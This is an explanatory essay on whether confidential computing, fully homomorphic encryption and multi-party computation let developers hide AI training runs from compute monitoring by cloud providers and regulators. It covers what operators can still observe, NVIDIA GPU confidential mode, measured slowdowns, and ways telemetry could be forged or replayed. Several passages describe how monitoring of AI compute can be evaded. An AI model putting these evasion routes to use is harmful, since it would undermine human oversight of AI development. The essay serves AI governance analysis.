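# Can anonymous and encrypted computing defeat the monitoring of AI compute?

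## What compute monitoring is and why encryption might defeat it

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute monitoring means collecting information on who uses large amounts of it, how much they use and for what kind of job. Many proposals for governing AI depend on this monitoring. The large cloud companies have started to sell confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it and is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading it. If customers can hide their data from the company whose chips they rent, it is unclear what that company could still tell a regulator.

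### Why chips are worth watching

Training uses data to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. The work in both is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

The largest training runs need so many of these operations that they are hard to hide. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a run of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most advanced available, about 90 days. The chips also had to sit close together because they constantly exchange results during training. So a big run needs a large building with power, cooling and fast networking, and an organisation able to pay for it. Chips are also easier to find, count and withhold than the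 other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects.

A few companies also own most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute in its worldwide data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But two of the developers that regulators most want to know about rent most of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

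A compute provider is a company that rents out access to chips in its data centres. The operator of a machine has physical and administrative control of it, and the tenant rents the machine and runs software on it. A workload is a particular job on a set of chips, such as training one model. A company that trains models in its own data centre is both tenant and operator, which is a problem for several of the proposals below.

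Leading labs have more compute than they did in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Based on figures from Heim and colleagues, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 3.5% of that for three months. A leading lab could now do a run that looked enormous in 2024 alongside its other work, so it is harder to infer what a lab is doing from the size of its fleet.

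### An early proposal: inspecting the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the early detailed schemes for monitoring AI compute. Its premise is that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ, at most, in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency exists partly to check which one a country is making.

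The scheme has three parts. Firmware (low-level software built into the chip) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up an undeclared stock. An inspector examines a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show that the recorded training would have produced the snapshots found there. The two sides use hashes, short digital fingerprints of the files, so that the developer does not have to hand over the model or the data.

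Shavit designed this scheme for an opponent who would like to break the rules but will do so only if they can still appear compliant. It aims to catch such an opponent with high probability, even one with the resources of a government hacking group. Shavit presents it as a high-level design with unsolved problems. It does not cover small-scale training or consumer hardware. Hundreds of thousands of older chips were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features, and governments may never locate some of them. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can also copy its weights without being detected.

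### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues asked for much less new machinery. Their idea was to use the information that compute providers already hold, and to make providers intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks are in the fight against money laundering. They gave providers four roles:

- **Securer:** protecting models, training data and trade secrets from theft.
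- **Record keeper:** keeping information about customers and how much compute they use, so that investigators can trace an incident back to somebody.
- **Verifier:** checking who customers are, and whether their workloads match what they declared.
- **Enforcer:** limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules.

A provider might keep most of its records private and report them to the government only when the law requires it or when it suspects a violation.

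How well a provider could do any of this depends on what it can observe. Heim and colleagues sorted the possibilities into five kinds of information, working from providers' published policies and from interviews:

| Kind of information | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
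| Billing records | Chips requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Readings from the cluster (the linked machines) | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some did | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code and data | The program, the training data, the settings | No, by design | Providers normally cannot inspect it at all |

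Their central claim is that the middle three rows are enough to determine the two most important facts, what kind of workload is running and how much compute it has used. They thought providers could likely recognise large-scale training and inference from these readings. Finer questions, such as whether a developer trained on a particular dataset or ran a particular safety test, belong to the bottom row. Providers could answer them only by looking at customers' code or data, which Heim and colleagues considered unacceptable.

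They acknowledged that a determined customer may disguise a workload or use false documents, and that AI is making convincing fakes easier to produce. A developer that owns its data centre, or has close financial ties to the company that does, has a reason to collude in false reports. Strict rules in one country may also push customers to another.

### The American threshold, now rescinded

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal, used Executive Order 14110 as its case study. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it is no longer in force. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners also had to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold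 would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

The department published a draft in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and models are selected by their capability in cyber operations.

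The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still uses a compute threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risk" (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). But the threshold of 10^26, often cited in this literature, no longer triggers reporting under that American order.

### Three things a customer might hide

"Hidden" or "private" computing can mean hiding any of three things, though people often talk about them as one. Suppose a hospital rents 500 chips for two weeks to train a model on patients' scans. It might want to hide the **content** of the job: the scans, the code and the finished model. It might also want to hide the job's **kind and size**, which here is a training run using 500 chips for two weeks. Or it might want to hide its own **identity**.

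Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. If the hospital encrypts everything, the provider still knows that it supplied 500 chips and whom it billed for them. If a criminal rents the same chips through a front company and encrypts nothing, the provider could in principle read every line of code without knowing whose it was.

Whether encryption threatens a rule depends largely on which of these the rule needs. A rule about the quantity of compute needs size and identity. The Commerce Department went further in its draft by asking providers to flag training runs partly according to what the resulting model could do, without explaining how anyone would determine that. Lu points out that this demand extends beyond usage figures towards the training data itself. Lu also thinks American constitutional law would treat the two differently. Requiring providers to report objective figures,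 such as the processing power used or the length of a run, is probably permissible. Compelling access to data that customers have encrypted may be an unlawful search, and making providers write decryption tools is likely compelled speech. If that is right, the law could prevent regulators from seeing the content of a job even where encryption did not.

### The worry as an argument

With those distinctions in place, the case that encryption defeats compute monitoring looks like this:

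1. Monitoring depends on what compute providers can observe.
2. Encryption removes too much of what they can observe.
3. Anonymity breaks the link between a workload and a responsible person.
4. No other signal fills the gap.
5. A dangerous actor can obtain enough hidden compute to matter.

Therefore, compute monitoring fails.

Premise 1 comes more or less directly from the approach of Heim and colleagues, which relies on providers' records and readings.

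Premise 2 is persuasive because an operator can ordinarily see so much. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains that customers can encrypt data in storage and in transit over a network, but that a cloud company can still read the memory of the virtual machines on its hardware "without any restrictions". Processor makers developed confidential computing to prevent this. The three dominant cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all offer it, and Lu quotes assurances from Amazon and Microsoft that their own staff cannot access the data it protects. But Premise 2 also requires that the operator lose *too much* visibility, and how much is too much depends on which rule the regulator is trying to enforce.

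Premise 3 concerns accountability. A provider may notice a suspicious training run and shut it down, but if the account is under a false name, the authorities don't know whom to question or prosecute, and the same person can open another account.

Premise 4 is about what remains visible after encryption, such as power consumption and network traffic, but these readings may not be trustworthy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that today's AI chips give few trustworthy readings of their own activity and that a well-resourced adversary can modify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) adds that an operator could invent a chip's readings, or replay those from an authorised job while a secret one runs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) are more hopeful. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, they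 built a detector that works from the chips' own readings and tested it on disguised training.

Premise 5 is about how much compute can be hidden. Someone can always hide a few chips, and Shavit accepts that no such system will detect training runs below some minimum size. The argument holds only if the hidden compute is enough to produce something dangerous, and how much is enough depends on which danger one is worried about.

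The actor doing the hiding seems to change halfway through the argument. Premises 2 and 3 suggest a tenant hiding things from an honest operator, while the forged readings behind premise 4 come from a dishonest operator deceiving a regulator. A tenant does not normally control the building's power meter, and an operator running its own secret project does not need encryption to hide that project from itself. The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the *same* actor.

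The word "fails" also depends on the standard used. By Shavit's standard, a system fails if a government hacking group can beat it. Heim and colleagues wanted a first line of detection, and they counted it as a benefit if disguising a workload cost the customer a lot of money. A system could fail Shavit's standard and still be well worth having by theirs.

### The case that the same hardware helps

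Some researchers think confidential computing could help monitoring rather than defeat it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas of a processor that make confidential computing possible. Besides keeping the operator out, they can produce an attestation, a signed report of which software the machine started. Gloria Z gives the example of a rule that every inference run must pass through approved access controls, safety filters and logging. A regulator could use attestations to check that the approved software was running, and nobody would need to collect users' conversations.

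Heim and colleagues similarly hoped that a developer could prove it had run a particular safety test, or had left a particular dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. They also thought foreign customers might be more willing to accept an oversight scheme run from another country, since a government cannot force a cloud company to hand over data the company cannot read.

This disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much information monitoring could lose to encryption. Someone who accepts premise 2 thinks encryption takes information away from providers. Heim and colleagues assume that providers already don't look at customers' code and data, because their own policies forbid it. On that assumption, a signed statement about the code gives a regulator more information than it had before.

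Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on this kind of hardware to convince users that the companies cannot see their data. Gloria Z observes that the check a user's device makes before connecting is very similar to the check an auditor would make. If so, companies have commercial reasons to pay for much of what a monitoring scheme would need.

None of this helps with a customer who declines to prove anything, unless proof becomes a condition of renting chips on a large scale. The approach also assumes that the chip's report is true. Gloria Z, who would like the approach to work, thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders have no good way to audit the hardware itself.

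## How confidential computing hides a job from the owner of the machine

A company that rents a server can encrypt its files on the disk (encryption at rest) and the data it sends over a network (encryption in transit). Neither helps much once the job starts, because the processor has to work on unencrypted data. The program decrypts the data into the machine's memory, where, as ANSSI pointed out, the operator can read it. Confidential computing adds protection for data while it is being processed (data in use).

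In confidential computing, the chip decrypts the data and works on them in the ordinary way, but inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, describes its processors in this mode as running "plaintext code on plaintext data". The secrecy comes from a barrier around the computation, so it depends on what can get through.

A cloud company usually divides each physical server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server, can normally read the memory of all of them. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE. Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (currently SEV-SNP). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential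 virtual machine gets its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts data coming back. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it cannot read the data in the machine's private memory.

These designs are meant to protect against an attacker who is, more or less, the owner of the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA assumes the attacker may control the operating system and the hypervisor, watch the wiring between chips, install altered firmware and even pull a chip out of the server, but not cut open the chip's packaging to probe the inside. A cloud company monitoring on behalf of a regulator has the same access as this attacker, so the hardware treats the two identically.

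### One job from start to finish

The hospital that wanted to train a model on patients' scans can serve as the example again. Its servers contain ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work in AI. NVIDIA's documents and the study by Gu and colleagues give roughly this sequence for one server:

1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. The setting has no effect until the reset.
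2. The GPU's firmware wipes the chip's memory and puts up a firewall against the rest of the machine. The chip loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts its memory with a new key and takes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded at launch. If anyone has changed the software, the hash comes out different.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, opens a secure session with the GPU. The session starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for establishing a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message. From this secret the driver and the GPU derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues' list for the H100 adds up to 44 keys.
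5. The hospital's software checks that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory, and the software follows a chain of five certificates from the chip back to NVIDIA. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The software fetches the GPU's attestation, a signed report containing 64 records of the chip's firmware and settings, and compares the hashes in it with the values NVIDIA publishes.
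7. The hospital checks the CPU's signed report on the virtual machine too. If both pass, it releases the keys that decrypt the scans and the model, and the training starts.
8. When the job is over, the operator resets the GPU. The firmware wipes the memory again, and the session keys are gone.

The operator decides whether a tenant can use confidential mode, because the command to turn it on comes from the operator's side of the machine. The operator could therefore refuse to offer it, or offer it only to customers whose identity has been verified. But the operator can't turn it off unnoticed. That would take a reset, which wipes the memory, and the tenant's next check would fail.

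The operator also triggers the resets and assigns the GPUs, so it knows which chips a tenant had and for how long, even without billing records. It can also cut off the network or the electricity, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) acknowledge in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the mode offers no defence against this. Of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave to cloud companies, confidential computing leaves the enforcer role intact and weakens the record keeper role only a little. It strengthens the securer role, since even a corrupt employee should be unable to copy the model. It causes a problem for the verifier role, which involves checking that a workload matches its description.

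In ordinary use, a regulator learns little about the tenant from attestation. The reports go to the tenant, as assurance about the provider's machine. The GPU's report covers the chip's firmware and settings, not the training program, so even a provider who obtained a copy would learn only that a genuine H100 was running in confidential mode. For a regulator to learn something about the tenant, someone would have to measure the tenant's software and send the regulator the result.

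NVIDIA could in principle estimate how many of its chips are starting confidential sessions by counting checks for revoked certificates, which were not designed for monitoring. Each check sends a request to NVIDIA's server about a particular chip. The count would be incomplete because NVIDIA also lets customers run the checks locally on machines with no outside connection.

### What the mode changes on the GPU

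The CPU blocks other devices, including GPUs, from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, so a GPU cannot fetch the data for an AI job directly. NVIDIA instead passes the data through "bounce buffers", areas of shared memory that any software on the machine can read. The driver encrypts the data before putting it there. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, and results return by the same route. The encryption changes with every message, so an attacker who records a message and sends it again gets an error.

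Once one of the GPU's computing units has used the protected region of memory, the hardware stops it from reaching memory outside that region. Only the engines that copy data can move anything out, and they encrypt it first. NVIDIA does not encrypt the GPU's own memory because it sits in the same package as the processor, which the company considers safe enough against everyday physical tools.

Large models need several GPUs at once, joined by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. With Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a tenant can put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine, but data travels between them unencrypted because NVIDIA left that encryption out to improve performance. Newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, encrypt these links.

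The firewall protects against the operator's software. Outside confidential mode, an administrator can read and change a GPU's control settings and read its memory. Servers also contain a small separate computer for remote maintenance, which lets technicians check temperatures, power and performance and access almost everything else. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode the GPU closes every path to the tenant's data and reduces the information still available to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail".

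NVIDIA also switches off the GPU's performance counters, which are circuits that count events inside the chip. Programmers use them to find out why their code is slow, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone could also use them "to infer the behavior of the device". The counters are a rich source of side channels, which are traces of a computation, such as its timing, that can reveal something about it even to someone without access to its data.

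A compute monitor is meant to infer the behaviour of the device. An operator in confidential mode loses most of the machine-level readings that Heim and colleagues hoped to use for this. The loss is a side effect of a security fix by NVIDIA's engineers, which closed a hole that also exposed some of the monitor's data.

The tenant loses the counters too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that NVIDIA's profiling tool stops tracing the GPU in this mode, and that one of the standard timers can return negative numbers. So even a cooperative developer could not keep a detailed hardware log for an inspector, but could still record coarser facts, such as how long each training step took. A development mode turns the counters back on, but it is for debugging, and the attestation report shows when somebody has used it. None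 of the three modes that NVIDIA described for the H100 (off, on and development) gives the counters to an outside auditor while keeping them from the operator.

Some rough readings are still available when GPUs run in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid recorded power draw and a utilisation percentage. But they controlled both the server and the virtual machine on it, so their results don't show how much an operator could read without the tenant's help.

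### What the operator can still read on an H100

NVIDIA publishes little about how the firewall works internally, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested it from the position of a hostile operator. An H100 has a block of control registers, small storage cells through which software sets up the chip and checks its state. Their program read the entire 16-megabyte block four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on, making about 4.2 million reads in each pass.

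| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to about 1,000. This is good evidence that the firewall does what NVIDIA says, at least for this chip with the firmware tested.

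The scan shows less about what a monitor could do with the thousand fields that remain readable. NVIDIA keeps some registers open so that the operator can manage the card, but it has not published what most of them contain, and Gu and colleagues called on the company to explain them. A single field that tracked the chip's activity from moment to moment would be more useful to a monitor than a thousand version numbers, but the scan could only count the fields, not identify what they contained. The zeros are also ambiguous, since a zero can mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address.

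They also looked at the traffic between the driver and the GPU, which passes through memory the operator can read. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of the commands but leaves much of the bookkeeping around them unencrypted, so an operator can see when commands go out and come back, but not what they contain. On one route, large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which might reveal their size. The commands for wiping freed memory are signed against tampering, but anyone on the host can read them.

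Gu and colleagues think such leaks could let an operator draw conclusions about a computation, but they did not try to distinguish training runs from other workloads. They also couldn't determine what is protected on the route that matters most here, which carries a customer's own data and programs to the GPU. NVIDIA's software for that route is closed, so they could only reason about what it ought to protect.

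A monitoring scheme would be unwise to depend on any of this. Gu and colleagues reported everything to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the bookkeeping and blur the timing. If the company does, an operator who had learned to recognise training runs from those traces would lose them with a software update. (Other researchers have found much more serious holes in the Intel and AMD technology underneath, but a regulator could hardly build a legal regime on breaking into its cloud companies' customers.)

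### What the protection costs in speed

If confidential mode halved the speed of a chip, few people would use it for anything large. Asad and Grunseid measured its effect on speed in June 2026 on a server with eight B200s. They ran each job on the same machine, disks and GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off.

| Job | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | under 1% |
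| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unadapted software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The GPU computes just as fast in confidential mode, but getting instructions and data to it takes longer. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer, and generating a single piece of text can involve nearly 200 commands. In a synthetic test, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when commands were sent one by one, and 4% longer when they were bundled together. Software that hasn't been adapted to confidential mode also slows down, because it normally copies each result back while the GPU works on the next one, and now it has to stop and wait.

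Confidential computing slows training more than inference because the GPUs constantly exchange results and the hardware has to encrypt every exchange. It lengthened a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters from 13.95 seconds to 15.8. When Asad and Grunseid trained the same model in a lower-precision number format, confidential computing made each step 24% longer, which is above the range in their summary. They attribute this to the shorter calculations, which make encrypted communication a larger share of each step. Software can remove most of the slowdown in inference, but they regard the slowdown in training as a limit set by the hardware.

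Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential AI loses little performance. Their method is careful, and they publish unflattering results too. The "1–3%" loss in their summary is for a favourable case, in which the model writes long answers. With answers of 256 tokens (word fragments), the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%.

The manufacturer's figures are similar. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a July 2026 post, advertises up to 98% of normal performance for inference on its B300 chips. Its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen settings. Only two settings reach 98% of normal performance, and the average is about 96%. The post has no figures for training. NVIDIA has an even greater stake in the results, but the two sets of figures agree well enough that it seems safe to assume that well-run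 inference loses a few per cent.

Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode does not increase power draw. When it slows a GPU down, the GPU spends more time idle and draws less power. They describe this as using no extra energy, which is right for well-configured jobs but wrong for badly configured ones. In one test of a well-configured job, the energy per token, calculated from their tables, was the same to within 1% with or without confidential mode. With unadapted software, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but output fell further, so each token took about 29% more energy. A well-run confidential job draws nearly the same power as an open one, so the mode does not disguise the job's power draw from someone measuring electricity outside the chip.

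### A run across thousands of machines

Neither benchmark used more than one server. The 90-day run of 10^26 operations that Heim and colleagues described would need 7,500 servers with eight H100s each. If the 13% slowdown held at that size, the run would take about 12 days longer. A developer with a serious reason to keep the content of the run secret would surely accept that delay. Heim and colleagues expected disguising the workload to reduce performance, and hiding only the content seems to reduce it much less.

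But the 13% might not hold. In an ordinary AI cluster, a network card can write directly into a GPU's memory using remote direct memory access (RDMA). Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between GPUs in different servers have to pass through both servers' CPUs, over the encrypted channel between CPU and GPU. In their tests, that channel carried between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 with confidential mode off. At those rates, moving 100 gigabytes over the channel would take about 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2.

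How much this would slow a real training run depends on how much data the servers have to exchange and how much of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are computing. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect. With B200 servers set up as in their tests, a confidential run across thousands of machines looks possible but could be a good deal slower than the single-server results suggest.

The slow networking is probably temporary. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are adopting a standard that lets a GPU or a network card join the protected area directly, which makes the bounce buffers unnecessary. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained the first parts of the necessary support in February 2026. In June, the kind of system that Asad and Grunseid tested still lacked the hardware and drivers. Regulators probably can't rely for long on slow networking to keep large runs out of confidential mode.

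Even then, the servers would have to exchange data through the operator's switches. Encryption hides the content of this traffic, but the operator can still measure how much there is and which machines it connects. Confidential mode removes much of the information available from inside the machine but leaves these cluster-level measurements largely unaffected.

### What customers could rent in late 2026

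The number of GPUs that can share one protected area has grown quickly. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed the B200 as supporting confidential jobs only on a single GPU. By July 2026, the company offered groups of eight with encrypted links, according to its post on performance. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, fills a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first product to extend confidential computing across all the processors and links in a rack.

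| System | GPUs in one protected group | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single | 1 | Not applicable |
| Hopper, eight-GPU server | 8 | No |
| Blackwell, eight-GPU server | 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes |

Cloud providers started running these racks in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in July, in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, that they were working at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 1 December, Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that Amazon's customers could rent them too. Even when a chip supports confidential mode, customers can use it only if the operator turns it on.

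In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, aimed at developers of the most advanced models. "Bare metal" means renting a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor on it. A Chinese news report, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), says NVIDIA extended confidential computing support at the same time to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers. Google was extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use 72-GPU Blackwell racks. The report also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support confidential deployments, but it doesn't give the number of chips involved. By late 2026 some of the biggest clouds and several specialists offered confidential GPUs, but it isn't known what share of their fleets ran in this mode or how large the largest confidential job was.

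The bare-metal version gives the owner of the building less to observe. NVIDIA describes it as a product for AI labs on dedicated machines, where the tenant controls all the software on the host and the infrastructure's owner stays outside the trusted area. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the operator relied on the software that hosts the virtual machine, but in the bare-metal version the tenant runs that software. The owner can still observe the power supply, the network, the maintenance hardware and the invoice.

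The first really large confidential jobs will probably be run by large renters such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have strong reasons to hide their extremely valuable model weights from a cloud company's staff and from anyone who hacks the company. They are also the customers whose identity a regulator least needs to check, because they rent under enormous contracts in their own names.

The growth from 8 GPUs to 72 does make a difference for smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues estimate that one H100 performs about 1.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days of training, so eight would perform about 1.3 × 10^22. A rack of 72 would perform about 1.2 × 10^23 even if its chips were no faster than H100s, and Rubin chips are two generations newer. That is above the rescinded American order's lower threshold, which covered models trained mainly on biological sequences. One rack can now do such a run without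 sending anything over the slow route between servers. The provider would know that a customer had rented 72 GPUs for three months, but it could not read the training data to see whether they were biological sequences or ordinary text, so it could not tell whether that threshold applied.

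## Computing on encrypted data without trusted hardware

Confidential computing is only as private as the chip is secure, because the data sit unencrypted inside it. Two cryptographic methods protect data without relying on the chip maker's security. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a cloud company computes on data that stay encrypted, and only the customer has the key. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), several companies each hold a random-looking piece of the data and compute on the pieces together. Both methods are far slower than ordinary computing, and they hide less of what a compute monitor wants to know than a trusted execution environment (TEE) does.

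### Adding two numbers without reading them

Most work on encrypted language models uses an FHE scheme called CKKS. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, give its formula, and a toy version with small whole numbers shows how it works. All the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,073 becomes 73. The customer's secret key is 123. To encrypt the number 3, the customer does the following:

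1. Multiply 3 by 10 and add a small random error, say 1, which gives 31.
2. Pick a random number, say 517, and multiply it by the key. The result is 63,591, which becomes 591.
3. Subtract 591 from 31. The result is −560, which becomes 440 after adding 1,000.
4. Send the pair (517, 440) to the cloud company.

Encrypting 4 in the same way, with an error of 2 and the random number 268, gives (268, 78). The company adds the two pairs and gets (785, 518). To decrypt this, the customer multiplies 785 by the key and drops the extra digits, which gives 555. Adding 518 gives 1,073, which becomes 73 after dropping the extra digit. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 7.

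The company has added 3 and 4 without seeing either number or the answer. Without the small errors, anyone who knew the original value of one encrypted number could work out the key with simple algebra. Real systems replace each of these small numbers with a polynomial that typically has 65,536 coefficients, each often thousands of bits long.

### Why multiplication is expensive

The errors did little harm in the addition, where the result before rounding was 7.3. Multiplication is less forgiving. The customer's two numbers with their errors were 31 and 42, and their product is 1,302. Both had been scaled up by 10, so the product is scaled up by 100, and the answer comes out as 13.02 when it should be 12. (It also no longer fits into three digits.)

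Real schemes start with many more digits. After each multiplication, the company scales the result down, which keeps the errors small but uses up some of the digits. When too few are left for another multiplication, the company has to refresh the data by bootstrapping, which means running the decryption formula on the encrypted data with an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with most of its digits restored.

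Bootstrapping makes computations of any length possible, but it is slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. One bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds on a B200, so the bootstraps alone would take about 85 seconds at that rate.

Neural networks also contain steps that aren't additions or multiplications. One of these, softmax, uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions. CKKS can only add, multiply and move values around, so programmers have to approximate such steps with polynomials. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to the exponential function near zero but much less accurate further away. It gives 2.67 instead of 2.72 when x is 1, and 39 instead of 148 when x is 5.

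A wider range of inputs requires a longer polynomial, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Language models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest, which widens the range. The company can't see which values are large, so it has to use the long polynomial for all of them.

### Splitting the data among several companies

In MPC, a customer could split the number 3 into 812, 455 and 736, which add up to 2,003, or 3 when only the last three digits count. The number 4 could become 129, 640 and 235. Three companies each receive one piece of each number, add their two pieces and keep the last three digits, which gives 941, 95 and 971. The customer adds these results to get 2,007, or 7 when only the last three digits count.

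Each company sees only random numbers, but if all three (or two, in some protocols) pool their pieces, they can read everything. The companies can add secret numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them, and a step like softmax takes many rounds of messages.

This traffic is the main overhead. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits a system called PUMA with the first MPC run of a 7-billion-parameter model, at about five minutes per token. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, report 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic for each token after the first. Another system, SIGMA, took 23 to 38 seconds per token on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but each query also needed 255 to 419 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance. Das, Azad and Saxena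 project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 terabytes of it.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that perform private inference with MPC, FHE or both. The largest model run under full protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. They found that only one of the 1,891 pairs of systems used assumptions similar enough to compare directly, so ranking the systems would mean little. But for every type of system they projected to 70 billion parameters, they estimated a slowdown of between 1,000 and 100,000 times, and a gap that large doesn't depend on their exact assumptions.

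MPC is an awkward way to hide from a monitor. The customer needs accounts with several companies, each of which keeps billing records and sees an unusual amount of traffic. A government with authority over all of them could presumably order them to combine their pieces of the data. A customer could guard against this by using a company in another country, but the distance would slow every round of messages.

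### What the operator still knows

With FHE, the cloud company carries out every addition and multiplication itself, so it normally knows which program it is running. Jayashankar and colleagues do not try to hide which model the customer uses, the size of the input or the number of tokens generated. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source FHE system called Themis, treat the model's design and weights, the length of the input and the running time as public.

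| Can the method hide this from the operator? | Confidential virtual machine | FHE | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's data | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the companies collude |
| The program | Yes | Normally no | Normally no |
| The model's weights | Yes | Not in the usual inference systems | Depends on the protocol |
| Chips used and running time | No | No | No |

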